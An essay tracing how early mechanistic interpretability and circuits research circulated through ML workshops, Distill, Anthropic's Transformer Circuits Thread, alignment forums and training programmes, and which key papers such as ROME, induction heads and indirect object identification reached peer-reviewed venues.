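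One of the 15 posters nonetheless tested an interpretability method directly. Harshay Shah, Prateek Jain and Praneeth Netrapalli asked whether input gradients highlight the features that a classifier needs. Input gradients are the derivatives $\partial S / \partial x_i$ behind the simplest saliency maps, and people who use these maps assume that a large derivative marks an important pixel. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli found that this assumption can fail badly for image classifiers trained in the usual way, although it held for classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. The organisers chose the paper for one of the three contributed talks, so it got more attention than most papers at the workshop.

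Four more posters were about pruning, which removes weights from a network while trying to preserve its performance. Two of them were about "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that can be trained alone to match the full network. Pruning and circuits research both involve finding a small part of a network that accounts for most of its performance. Judging by their titles, though, these posters were about how to find such parts and why they train well, not what the parts compute.

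Two years later, the organisers of *Mathematical and Empirical Understanding of Foundation Models* (ME-FoMo) understood science in a sense much closer to interpretability. The workshop met in Kigali and online on 4 May 2023, during ICLR. Foundation models, such as GPT-3, are trained on large and varied data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. The organisers considered them poorly understood, partly because large-scale training had given them unanticipated abilities. According to the description published by ICLR, the organisers wanted to highlight research that improves understanding of these models, and planned to interpret "understanding" liberally.

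Their submission rules were also liberal. ME-FoMo set a limit of four pages and accepted unfinished work, papers under review elsewhere, and papers that a conference outside machine learning had recently accepted (*Important Dates and Links*, 2023). An NLP researcher with an interpretability paper at an ACL conference could therefore show it to a machine learning audience without writing anything new.

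The programme of ICLR's *Mathematical and Empirical Understanding of Foundation Models (ME-FoMo)* workshop lists 42 posters, with authors for 37 and titles for none. At least one was probably on circuits, because the listed authors include William Merrill, Nikolaos Tsilivis and Aman Shukla, who wrote "A Tale of Two Circuits" around that time. Their paper is on grokking, which happens when a network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts to get new examples right. They explained it as a competition in which a small subnetwork that generalises takes over from a larger one that doesn't.

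Other papers are harder to classify. Damai Dai and colleagues probably presented their argument that a language model learning from examples in its prompt does something similar to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. This is a claim about internal computation, but they based it mainly on a mathematical comparison and did not trace a circuit. Counting papers like theirs would raise the total to perhaps a handful out of 42.

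The talks had a similar mix. Most of the seven spotlight talks were about learning theory, prompting or better ways to train. The exception was a paper on how different training objectives affect the internal representations of image models. Sanjeev Arora, an invited speaker, talked about locating skills in language models after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). He and his co-authors had found that about 0.01% of a model's weights could account for more than 95% of its performance on the new task, but they had not explained how those weights produce the skill, as a circuit analysis would.

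ICLR's *2nd Workshop on Mathematical and Empirical Understanding of Foundation Models* (ME-FoMo) took place in May 2024. Its organisers still thought that understanding of these models lagged far behind their performance.

### Attribution at scale

ATTRIB took place in New Orleans on 15 December 2023, the day before XAI in Action. Its full name, "Attributing Model Behavior at Scale", is also the subtitle of *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), a paper that two of the workshop's seven organisers, Sam Park and Andrew Ilyas, had co-written earlier that year. *TRAK* describes the goal of data attribution as tracing a model's predictions back to its training data.

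A data attribution method gives every training example $i$ a score $\tau_i(x)$ for its influence on the model's output for an input $x$. One can test the scores by retraining the model on part of the data, $S'$, and checking whether the sum

$$\sum_{i \in S'} \tau_i(x)$$

predicts how the output changes from one choice of $S'$ to another. The difficulty is cost. As Park and colleagues explained, the cheap methods were often inaccurate for deep networks, while the accurate ones required researchers to train thousands of models. They designed TRAK to get comparable accuracy from a handful.

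The workshop's organisers used "attribution" in a much wider sense. The 2024 organisers, who included four of the original seven, defined the problem in the abstract published by NeurIPS as relating a model's behaviour to the factors that produced it, including its training data, training algorithm, architecture and size. They also asked, as circuits researchers do, how to attribute abilities to parts of a model, for example by finding which subnetwork of a language model implements addition. The papers accepted in 2023 suggest that the organisers already had this wider sense in mind.

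One of the circuits posters shows how close the two uses of the word can be. Researchers often look for circuits with activation patching. They run a model on one prompt, replace the activation (the numerical output) of one component with its value from a different prompt, and measure how much the answer changes. A large change suggests that the component matters. Testing every connection in a model this way takes a separate run for each. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated all the effects at once. If $a$ is an activation on the first prompt, $a'$ is its value on the second and $L$ measures the model's answer, the approximate effect of the replacement is

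$$\Delta L \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

The method needs only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, which calculates the derivatives. The paper reported that it beat all existing automated methods for finding circuits. A basic saliency map uses the same kind of derivative, but measures the response to a pixel instead of an internal activation. Circuits researchers had wanted to distance themselves from saliency maps, but some were now using related mathematics to decide where in a network to look.

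#### What the papers were about

The programme of NeurIPS's *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)* workshop lists 30 papers by author only. Most of these authors released a paper on a matching subject in 2023 or soon afterwards, so the listed papers can be classified approximately.

| Subject | Papers | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits and internals | About 13 | What does this attention head do? Which components carry out this task? |
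| Training data | About 8 | Which examples caused this output? Which data should developers remove? |
| Other | About 9 | Why does test error sometimes peak and then fall as models grow? |

The boundaries between groups are debatable, and different choices would move two or three papers. Konz (2023) announced a talk on "Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data", which fits both of the first two groups, but the table counts it under training data. The "other" group includes a paper by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, probably the one showing that a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". That paper could reasonably be counted under training data too.

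The circuits and internals group was varied. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues studied attention heads that advance an item to the next in its sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". They found such heads in several families of language models, with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, and could edit what a head did by adding and subtracting the features it relied on. Achyuta Rajaram, Jacob Andreas (a speaker at the 2021 debugging workshop) and colleagues probably presented a method for automatically finding circuits in vision networks. Criticism came from Alex Fulleringer and colleagues, who had shown that an adversary can manipulate the images researchers use to interpret neurons.

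Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, both well-known members of the mechanistic interpretability community, co-wrote five of the 13 papers between them, including one together. The other eight came from groups with less connection to that community, among them an academic team led by Lily Weng and one that included Dan Alistarh, who specializes in making models smaller and faster. So by late 2023 the workshop was attracting researchers who studied model internals but were outside that small community.

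#### What the list leaves out

At least three ATTRIB papers are missing from the list of 30. Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares ways of altering the prompt and of measuring the effect, and shows that these choices can change which components seem important. Chughtai's *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), which is marked as an ATTRIB paper, studies how language models complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Both are explicitly mechanistic. The third is by Elan Rosenfeld, who gave a contributed talk but has no entry among the posters. Adding the three would bring the total to at least 33, with about 15 on circuits and internals.

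Adding up the counts from different workshops would overstate how much interpretability research there was, because the same paper can be counted more than once. It would also make one group's work look like the output of several. The paper on successor heads, for example, also appears in the records of SoLaR, a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on socially responsible language modelling, and Gould and colleagues presented it again as a poster at the ICLR 2024 main conference.

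At ATTRIB, circuits and internals made up over 40% of the listed papers but only one of the four contributed talks. NeurIPS's *Contributed papers (4 presentations)* lists Gould, Konz, Rosenfeld and Theodora Worledge as the speakers. Konz's talk was partly about training data, and Worledge's was probably about different kinds of attribution for language models, including citations. The other listed papers were presented as posters. Researchers on circuits and on training data were in the same building that day, and the programme included a panel on a subject they now shared, NeurIPS's *The Future of Attribution in ML (Panel)* (2023). Nobody appears to have published attendance figures for the posters, so it is unknown how many people came to read the circuits papers or how many of them were new to the subject.

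## Where did circuits research circulate outside the conferences?

Circuits researchers published their first results in Distill, an online journal that stopped accepting submissions in July 2021. Afterwards their work appeared mainly on a website run by Anthropic and on two linked forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They also shared results in chat groups, training programmes and small meetings, and posted a few of the best-known papers on arXiv, a public server where machine learning researchers share papers before, or instead of, publishing them formally.

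Most of the written work was free to read. Getting a response from people who understood the subject was harder, and the difficulty varied by venue.

### Distill and the Circuits thread

Distill, a peer-reviewed journal made of web pages, published from 2016 to 2021. In *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, its founders explained that they started it because academic publishing still revolved around the PDF. Researchers who made something else, such as an interactive diagram, often got no credit unless they also wrote a conventional paper about it. According to Distill's submission guide, articles had no word limit and appeared in Google Scholar, and a suitable one often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate.

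This format suited the Circuits thread, which reported about a year of work reverse engineering an image classifier. Many of its claims were about patterns in the weights between neurons, and readers could click on a neuron to see its weights. The thread also reported experiments. In one experiment, the researchers wrote by hand the weights for a family of neurons that detect curves, put them into the network in place of the learned ones, and compared its performance. If handwritten neurons can do the same job, the researchers' account of what the learned ones compute is probably right, at least in outline.

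Reviewers for the journal Distill commented on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the editors made the discussion public when an accepted article came out. The editors' first assessment took roughly one to four weeks, and peer review another one to three months. Readers could also raise problems publicly after publication, whereas objections raised at a workshop poster are usually not recorded. If an author ignored a serious problem, Distill's editors could display it in the margin of the article.

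People outside the original team could also use an open channel on Distill's Slack, a chat service, to suggest articles or critical comments for the Circuits thread. The existing authors decided what to include. Distill did not consider articles that were largely the same as something formally published elsewhere, so a Distill article, unlike most workshop papers, couldn't also go to a conference's main track.

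### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021, three weeks before ICML's workshop on explainable AI, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which it said might become indefinite and later did. Existing threads could continue, but the last article in the Circuits thread had come out in April. Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, who had both written for the thread, drafted the announcement with Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam.

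The editors had founded the journal believing that authors would get academic credit for unusual work if a journal published it. After four years they no longer believed this. More liberal institutions seemed to take good interactive articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones didn't, even when a journal had published them. The editors also concluded that a lack of venues wasn't the main obstacle for authors, since the articles took an enormous amount of work and few people were good at both research and design.

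The editors thought Distill had been most useful for its mentoring and for their own articles, and that both conflicted with running a journal. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early submissions, helping with diagrams and writing, and then had to accept or reject papers by people they had been supporting. Their advice often came too late to change a project's foundations. An editor who had contributed enough to deserve co-authorship could no longer judge the paper independently. Critics also saw editors publishing in their own journal as a kind of corruption, and the editors had held back several articles as a result, even though they thought readers would have found them valuable.

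Distill's editors thought these conflicts had helped cause burnout among its volunteers. The volunteers wanted to help authors but had to reject many of them, and could not keep up the standard set by the early articles. Reviews had become slower and more like those of an ordinary journal. The editors also worried that Distill's existence might discourage someone else from starting a better version.

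They expected self-publication to replace journals for most papers. They saw benefits in peer review, such as catching errors, giving junior researchers feedback and, if reviewers don't know who the authors are, supporting fairness, but they doubted that journals were an effective way to get them. They argued that most papers have an audience of a handful of researchers, the same people whom journals ask to review them. Authors who ask colleagues for comments often get faster and more constructive ones, because the authors control the process and the colleagues aren't deciding whether to accept the paper. Joint authors who wanted a neutral place to publish could set up a standalone website for their project.

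None of these reasons is specific to interpretability. Those about peer review and institutional credit would apply to almost any journal, and those about mentoring and design to any journal with Distill's ambitions. The complaint about editors' own articles is more relevant to circuits research, because Olah was both an editor and the best-known author in the area, though the editors did not name the articles that critics objected to in their announcement. They argued from experience and gave no data on, for example, how hiring committees treated Distill papers. Their argument for informal review is most convincing for authors who already have expert colleagues. A student whose department had nobody working on circuits could post a paper online, but would have had more trouble getting criticism beforehand.

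### Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread

Olah and some of his co-authors, who had moved to Anthropic, had the colleagues and resources to publish their own work. On 22 December 2021, the company released *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on a new website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models. The researchers wrote on the site's home page that they would previously have submitted their work to Distill. With Distill on hiatus, they were following the example of David Ha, a researcher who had built websites for individual projects and whom Distill's editors had also held up as a model.

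They released more than a paper at the launch. The site also had exercises for readers, descriptions of their software and a set of rough, informal video talks. A forum post announcing the launch, *Transformer Circuits*, recommended watching the videos as a way into the research. Seven full-length papers followed the Distill pattern over the next two years, counting the first:

| Date | Paper | Subject | On arXiv |
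|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits | How very small language models compute their predictions | No |
| March 2022 | In-context Learning and Induction Heads | How models continue repeated patterns | September 2022 |
| June 2022 | Softmax Linear Units | A design change that makes more neurons understandable | No |
| September 2022 | Toy Models of Superposition | How networks store more features than they have neurons | September 2022 |
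| January 2023 | Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent | How toy models memorise their training data | No |
| March 2023 | Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream | Why some internal coordinates have special significance | No |
| October 2023 | Towards Monosemanticity | Extracting understandable features from a small model | No |

Only the two papers with a date in the last column are known to have also gone on arXiv. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explained how a model completes "ABABA". It appeared on the Thread on 8 March, so researchers who followed only arXiv would have missed it for about six months.

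Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put their results on arXiv within weeks. Their paper shows why this line of research could do without a conference for a while. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of five numbers, called features, into two numbers and then recover all five. If $x$ is the original list, $W$ the matrix that compresses it and $b$ a list of constants, the network's reconstruction is

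$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When the features were usually all active at once, the network kept the two most important and ignored the others. When each feature was rarely active, the network packed more of them into the same two numbers, at the cost of some interference between them. This is called superposition, and it would help explain why single neurons in real models often respond to several unrelated things.

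*Toy Models of Superposition* came with a notebook that reproduces some of its main figures, and its small networks take little compute to train, so readers could check the results themselves. The paper ends with a comments section (zunyibrt, 2025, *Mech Interp*). Researchers from outside Anthropic were invited to write for it, and some reported replicating parts of the work. Their comments are signed and public, unlike most workshop reviews. But the authors chose the commentators, so a sceptic they didn't know was unlikely to be included.

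The site also published work that would never have become a paper. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* contains developing ideas and minor points, which the team wanted readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A four-page workshop paper serves a similar purpose, but the team could publish these notes at any time and at any length.

Outsiders could not submit their own work to the website. Anthropic's researchers mentioned possible collaborations with other institutions, and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard co-authored the superposition paper, but the website was essentially one company's publication. Distill's editors had warned that outside authors might feel less comfortable collaborating on a paper published on another group's website.

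### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

The two forums were more open. Anyone could open an account and post on LessWrong, a discussion site where risks from advanced AI are a frequent subject. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, which is for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Only approved members could post there directly, but their posts also appeared on LessWrong, where any registered user could comment. Posts with more votes from readers were easier to find.

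The forums were fast. Tom Lieberum published an explanation of the tensor products in Anthropic's first Thread paper on 24 December 2021, two days after the paper came out. LessWrong's list of posts under the heading *Transformer Circuits* also shows that a forum post was often a pointer to work hosted elsewhere. Here are five examples from the list:

| Date | Post | Where the content was | Comments |
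|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Lieberum's explanation of tensor products | On the forum | 2 |
| November 2022 | Walkthrough of a circuits paper with its authors | YouTube | 15 |
| July 2023 | Study of circuits in Chinchilla, a large language model | arXiv | 3 |
| August 2023 | Walkthrough of a paper on finding circuits automatically | YouTube | 1 |
| September 2023 | Interpretation of OpenAI's speech recognition model | On the forum | 13 |

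These are only examples, but they suggest that feedback varied a lot. A post might get a dozen comments or almost none, and no editor made sure that anyone read it.

People could also learn about the research through videos. In *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, Neel Nanda read through the paper, which he co-wrote, with Charles Frye, who teaches deep learning. Nanda asked viewers whether newcomers could follow. The two covered only part of the paper, and Nanda planned a second video.

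Comments were most useful when they came from someone working on the same problem. Researchers often identify induction heads, the components that continue repeated patterns, by giving a model repeated sequences of random tokens. In an exchange on the LessWrong page *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*, Arora asked Alexandre Variengien whether this test might miss some heads, because random text is so unlike training text. Variengien wasn't confident of the answer, but he shared related evidence that his group had not yet made public.

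Other comments were less useful to the author. When somebody linked to *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), a note by Olah on the aims of the field, a reader replied by proposing a standard based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The reader suggested that researchers look for new kinds of models if neural networks could not meet it. Anyone could comment, so authors had to judge which comments were worth their time.

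The forums also helped groups build on each other's ideas quickly. After the superposition paper, several researchers tried to separate the overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. Sharkey then posted a fuller paper on arXiv with Hoagy Cunningham and three others in September 2023, and Anthropic published Towards Monosemanticity on its Thread the next month. In about a year, the method went from a suggestion to results from at least two separate teams, which did not need a workshop to find out about each other.

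### Chat groups, training programmes and hackathons

Much of the discussion took place in chat groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe give as examples a Discord reading group and a Slack workspace called Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability. Members could ask a question and get an answer the same day, but people had to know a group existed to join it. Later readers generally can't search or cite the conversations, which makes the chat groups the hardest part of the field's early history to reconstruct.

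Alignment researchers valued this kind of contact. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* describes a survey that opened in March 2022 and got 22 responses. Respondents spent little of their time discussing ideas with others or getting feedback, but many thought it was some of their most valuable time. One spent under 2% of their time on such discussions, found them more valuable than anything else and still lacked a network. Another thought the biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was good or worth sharing. The respondents were alignment researchers in general, but at least one worked on interpretability and spent 70–75% of that time coding and debugging.

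Training programmes gave newcomers feedback from a mentor. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which began in 2021, as a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, ran a shorter programme called REMIX in the winter of 2022–23, in which participants worked together on the internals of language models. The evidence that Variengien shared with Arora came from REMIX. Both programmes selected their participants, so they reached relatively few people, but they supervised them more closely than any of the other venues did.

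Hackathons were easier to join. Apart Research, another AI safety organisation, ran a weekend event on interpretability in November 2022 and one on mechanistic interpretability in January 2023. Teams chose a small problem and wrote a short report, which judges reviewed. Few circuits could be worked out properly in two days, so these events were better for learning the methods and finding collaborators than for producing finished results.

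### Meetings in 2023

Circuits researchers also met at events independent of the big conferences. In February 2023, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised a two-day workshop on AI alignment for about 80 people. *Alignment Workshop Talks* lists the speakers, who included Roger Grosse on influence functions and Aleksander Madry on faster ways to predict a model's behaviour from its training data. Ten months later, the ATTRIB workshop at NeurIPS brought these subjects together with circuits.

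Olah's talk at the workshop was *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. The audience in the room was small, but FAR AI, a research organisation, later published a recording under the same title that anyone could watch. In it, Olah singled out one question he considered central and said researchers could work on it without much computing power. This was a good reason for university researchers, who could rarely afford to train large models, to take it up.

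The meeting closest to a dedicated workshop took place at MIT on 6–7 May 2023. MIT's *Artificial Neuroscience Conference Registration* form describes it as a conference on mechanistic interpretability. The organisers offered to print accepted posters for free and invited requests for hotel rooms and travel money. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the meeting invite-only. The form does not mention invitations, but the organisers may have sent the link only to people they had invited. Attending was probably cheaper than going to NeurIPS or ICML, where most participants have to find money for travel and registration.

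The programme covered more than circuits. Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe AGI*, argued that current alignment methods were important but could not provide hard guarantees, and outlined how AI systems that work with mathematical proofs might do so. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, long-established NLP interpretability researchers also spoke at the meeting. A normal workshop would still have been more accessible to an outsider with an unfamiliar result who knew none of the organisers, because anyone can submit to it.

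### How much of the work stayed outside?

Saphra and Wiegreffe write, without giving a count, that until mid-2023 researchers shared most mechanistic interpretability work on blogs, forums and chat services or at invite-only workshops, and rarely put their findings on arXiv or in academic venues. This was partly deliberate, because a few members of the alignment community argued against publishing at all. Saphra and Wiegreffe discussed their historical account with Olah and Nanda, both insiders in the mechanistic community.

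The best-known count seems to support them at first. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected alignment research from several sources, including 2,138 items from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, or about three forum posts for every paper. They then used software to group the research by similarity of text, without preset categories, to see which subfields emerged.

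The count was not designed to test a claim about circuits, though, and it has several limits for this purpose:

- It covers all alignment research, and none of the groups the software found was about interpretability.
- Kirchner and colleagues published in June 2022, before Toy Models of Superposition and most of the other work that Saphra and Wiegreffe have in mind.
- It gives a short forum post the same weight as a long paper. Six researchers had each written more than 60 items.
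- The number of arXiv papers seemed to fall after 2019, but the team traced this to how they had collected the data. The original figures therefore probably understate the number of papers.

Kirchner and colleagues also found that applied work was more likely to go on arXiv than theoretical work. Most circuits research is experimental, so its share of formal papers could easily have been higher than one in four. About half of the 22 respondents to the same team's survey, described above, shared their research mainly on the Alignment Forum. That share may be too high, because the team advertised the survey in an online post that forum users were more likely to see.

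Anthropic's Thread is a smaller but more relevant test of the statement that findings rarely got to arXiv. From December 2021 to October 2023 it published seven full-length papers and five notes or short updates, not counting exercises, videos and software. Two of these twelve articles were on arXiv, which fits the statement, but those two, on induction heads and superposition, were among the most influential papers in the field. The statement is therefore more accurate about the number of items than about the work people were most likely to read.

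The result also depends on who counts as a mechanistic interpretability researcher. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to this community if its lead authors entered the field through it or the associated alignment community, and to the NLP interpretability community if they have close ties to the ACL conferences. Under this definition, a paper that traced a computation inside a language model could count as NLP research because of who wrote it. The result is therefore about one group of people, and it doesn't show that most research on the internals of models was appearing on forums.

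The change plausibly happened in mid-2023. The study of circuits in Chinchilla went on arXiv that July, and by December papers on circuits and other model internals were probably the largest group at the ATTRIB workshop. Forum posts continued, though, and the interpretation of OpenAI's speech model, posted in September 2023, had more votes than any other post in the table above.

A better test would count only interpretability work and separate full papers from short notes. Much of the material is available in the collection that Kirchner and colleagues started, now called StampyAI's *Alignment Research Dataset*. Volunteers still maintain it and the code that gathers its contents. The count would still miss chat groups and private meetings, so it would underestimate how much circuits research circulated informally.

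## Which early mechanistic papers reached peer-reviewed venues, and how?

Nine of the twelve early papers traced in this section reached a peer-reviewed venue, seven of them in the main track of NeurIPS or ICLR. Anthropic published the other three on its own website. Most of the seven main-track papers are not known to have appeared at a workshop first.

### The twelve papers

Each paper came out between 2021 and 2023 and either explained part of a trained network's internal computation or introduced a method for doing so. Later researchers also often cite or build on these papers, so the sample is biased. Acceptance at a conference helps make a paper famous, and few people remember a rejected paper that its authors gave up on. Nine out of twelve is therefore probably well above the success rate of mechanistic work in general.

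Some of the papers came from outside the mechanistic interpretability community, and it was not always clear which work counted as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Neel Nanda, in a 2022 guide to the field, counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the paper on factual editing, but counted that paper's editing method as non-mechanistic.

In the table, the first public version is the first one with the authors' names on it, since ICLR also posts anonymous submissions during review. The last column gives the number of calendar months from that version to the start of the conference. A dash under "Workshop" means no workshop presentation is known.

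| Paper | First public version | Workshop | Peer-reviewed publication | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | June 2021, arXiv | – | NeurIPS 2021 | 6 |
| Mathematical framework | December 2021, Anthropic's site | – | None | – |
| Factual editing (ROME) | February 2022, arXiv | – | NeurIPS 2022 | 9 |
| Induction heads | March 2022, Anthropic's site | – | None | – |
| Grokking progress measures | August 2022, Alignment Forum | – | ICLR 2023 | 9 |
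| Toy models of superposition | September 2022, Anthropic's site | – | None | – |
| Othello-GPT | October 2022, arXiv | – | ICLR 2023 | 7 |
| Indirect object identification | November 2022, arXiv | ML Safety, NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | 6 |
| Sparse autoencoders | December 2022, Alignment Forum | ATTRIB, NeurIPS 2023 | ICLR 2024 | 17 |
| Automated circuit discovery | April 2023, arXiv | – | NeurIPS 2023 | 8 |
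| Copy suppression | October 2023, arXiv | ATTRIB, NeurIPS 2023 | BlackboxNLP 2024 | 13 |
| Attribution patching | October 2023, arXiv | ATTRIB, NeurIPS 2023 | BlackboxNLP 2024 | 13 |

NeurIPS and ICLR both take place about seven months after their submission deadlines, so the six papers that took nine months or less were probably accepted at the first conference their authors tried after releasing them.

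### Causal abstraction and factual editing

Atticus Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts wrote *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) to test whether a network solves a task by the steps a person would describe. Their main example was BERT deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote a simple causal model of the task, in which one variable stands for the relation between the objects of the two sentences, then looked for a place inside BERT that plays the same role.

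To test a location $L$ for a variable $V$, they ran BERT on an example $e$ but overwrote the activation at $L$ with its value from another example $e'$. They made the matching swap in the causal model. The test succeeds if the network $\mathcal{N}$ and the causal model $\mathcal{C}$ then give the same answer:

$$\mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow \mathcal{N}_L(e')}(e) = \mathcal{C}_{V \leftarrow \mathcal{C}_V(e')}(e)$$

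BERT did not pass for every pair of examples, so the researchers also measured partial success. They took 1,000 examples, linked any two for which the swap worked in both directions, and searched for the largest group in which every pair was linked. For almost every variable, some location in BERT had a sizeable group like this. On those examples, the causal model was an accurate simplification of what BERT computed. Researchers could now test and refute a claim such as "this layer represents the relation between the objects".

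The paper appeared at NeurIPS six months after the preprint. Geiger and Potts had published a forerunner with Kyle Richardson in November 2020 at BlackboxNLP, an NLP workshop with its own proceedings, so this line of work started at a workshop. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) cites the forerunner.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues studied where a language model stores a fact and whether they could change it. They added noise to the subject of a sentence until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored its internal activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. These were mostly in the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name.

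Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix $W$ in such a layer as a memory that turns keys into values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), a follow-up on a different kind of language model, uses the example of making a model believe that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England. If $k_*$ is the key for Macron and $v_*$ is a value that leads the model to answer "England", the method looks for a change $\Delta$ such that

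$$(W + \Delta)\,k_* \approx v_*$$

The simplest solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top}{k_*^\top k_*}$$

which is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. ROME uses a refined version that disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible.

Meng and his colleagues acknowledged that ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and the same fact starting from "The Space Needle" need separate edits. Even after a successful edit, the model will make plausible guesses about related facts that are likely to be false. They presented ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge. The NeurIPS proceedings list the paper alphabetically, under Andonian, Bau and colleagues (2022).

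### Three papers that skipped review

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", by researchers at Anthropic, analyses transformers small enough to understand completely. It shows that a model without attention layers can only learn which token tends to follow which, and that one attention layer adds patterns with a gap, such as "keep … in mind". With two layers, attention heads in the second can use the output of heads in the first, which is how induction heads arise.

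Olsson and colleagues then found that induction heads form early in training, at about the time models suddenly get better at using earlier text in a prompt. They had causal evidence that the heads were responsible in small models, but mostly correlational evidence in larger ones. Conference reviewers often ask authors to close this kind of gap or state it more clearly.

Elhage and colleagues' paper on superposition implied that researchers who study neurons one by one are looking at the wrong units.

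None of these three papers was published in a peer-reviewed venue. Anthropic does not seem to have explained each case, but the site's format made a conference less attractive because the papers were long and interactive, while NeurIPS and ICLR limited the main text to around nine pages. Researchers at a company also depend less on conference publications than doctoral students do.

Conference papers also relied on early mechanistic work that was not published at conferences. The sparse autoencoder paper accepted at ICLR 2024 starts from the idea of superposition. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* cites an Alignment Forum post on testing interpretability hypotheses alongside papers from NeurIPS.

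### Three papers at ICLR 2023

Three of the twelve papers appeared at ICLR in Kigali in May 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite two of them, one on grokking and one on indirect object identification, as examples of the mechanistic community starting to publish at academic conferences.

#### Grokking

The grokking paper began as an independent project by Neel Nanda, who posted it on the Alignment Forum in August 2022. He and his co-authors trained a tiny transformer to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo a fixed number $P$, as on a clock with $P$ hours. The network first memorised the training examples and only much later began to get new ones right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that it had learned. The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle and combines the two rotations using trigonometric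 identities. For each possible answer $c$ it then in effect computes

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{P}(a+b-c)\right)$$

for a few different frequencies $k$. This is at its largest when $c$ is the correct sum. The correct answer gets the maximum at every frequency, so it stands out when the network adds the terms together.

"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability", published at ICLR 2023, tested its account of a network's algorithm by removing parts of the computation and checking whether the network failed as predicted. Knowing the algorithm also made it possible to measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. The network first memorised answers, then gradually built the circuit, and then removed the memorised answers, so the seemingly sudden change had developed gradually inside the network.

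*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) received an oral presentation at ICLR, which placed it in the top 25% of accepted papers. According to the conference record, its authors submitted it under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", a broad category on the submission form that covered interpretability, AI safety, fairness, privacy and ethics.

#### Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without the board or the rules. They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Small nonlinear probes succeeded for nearly every square, while linear ones did much worse.

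"Emergent World Representations", which ICLR 2023 ranked in its top 5%, tested whether a network trained on Othello games used the board state encoded in its activations. When the researchers altered the activations so that a probe would read a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This was evidence against the view that sequence models only learn surface statistics, at least for a small model of a game.

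Nanda later found that a linear probe also works if it classifies pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. He first shared this result online, then published it with Lee and Wattenberg at BlackboxNLP 2023.

#### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". In outline, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name into the prediction.

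The full circuit had 26 attention heads in seven classes. Wang and his colleagues evaluated it with three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone should do the task about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: the circuit should contain everything the model uses for the task.
- Minimality: the circuit should contain nothing unnecessary.

The results mostly supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps, which the abstract acknowledges. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda thought the circuit was perhaps only the third well-understood one in a real model.

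The work was done at Redwood Research, and its first author, Kevin Wang, was new to the field. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* course notes describe him as a Harvard freshman. According to the notes, this paper was one of a few that moved the field in 2022 from studying single components to tracing whole circuits for a task.

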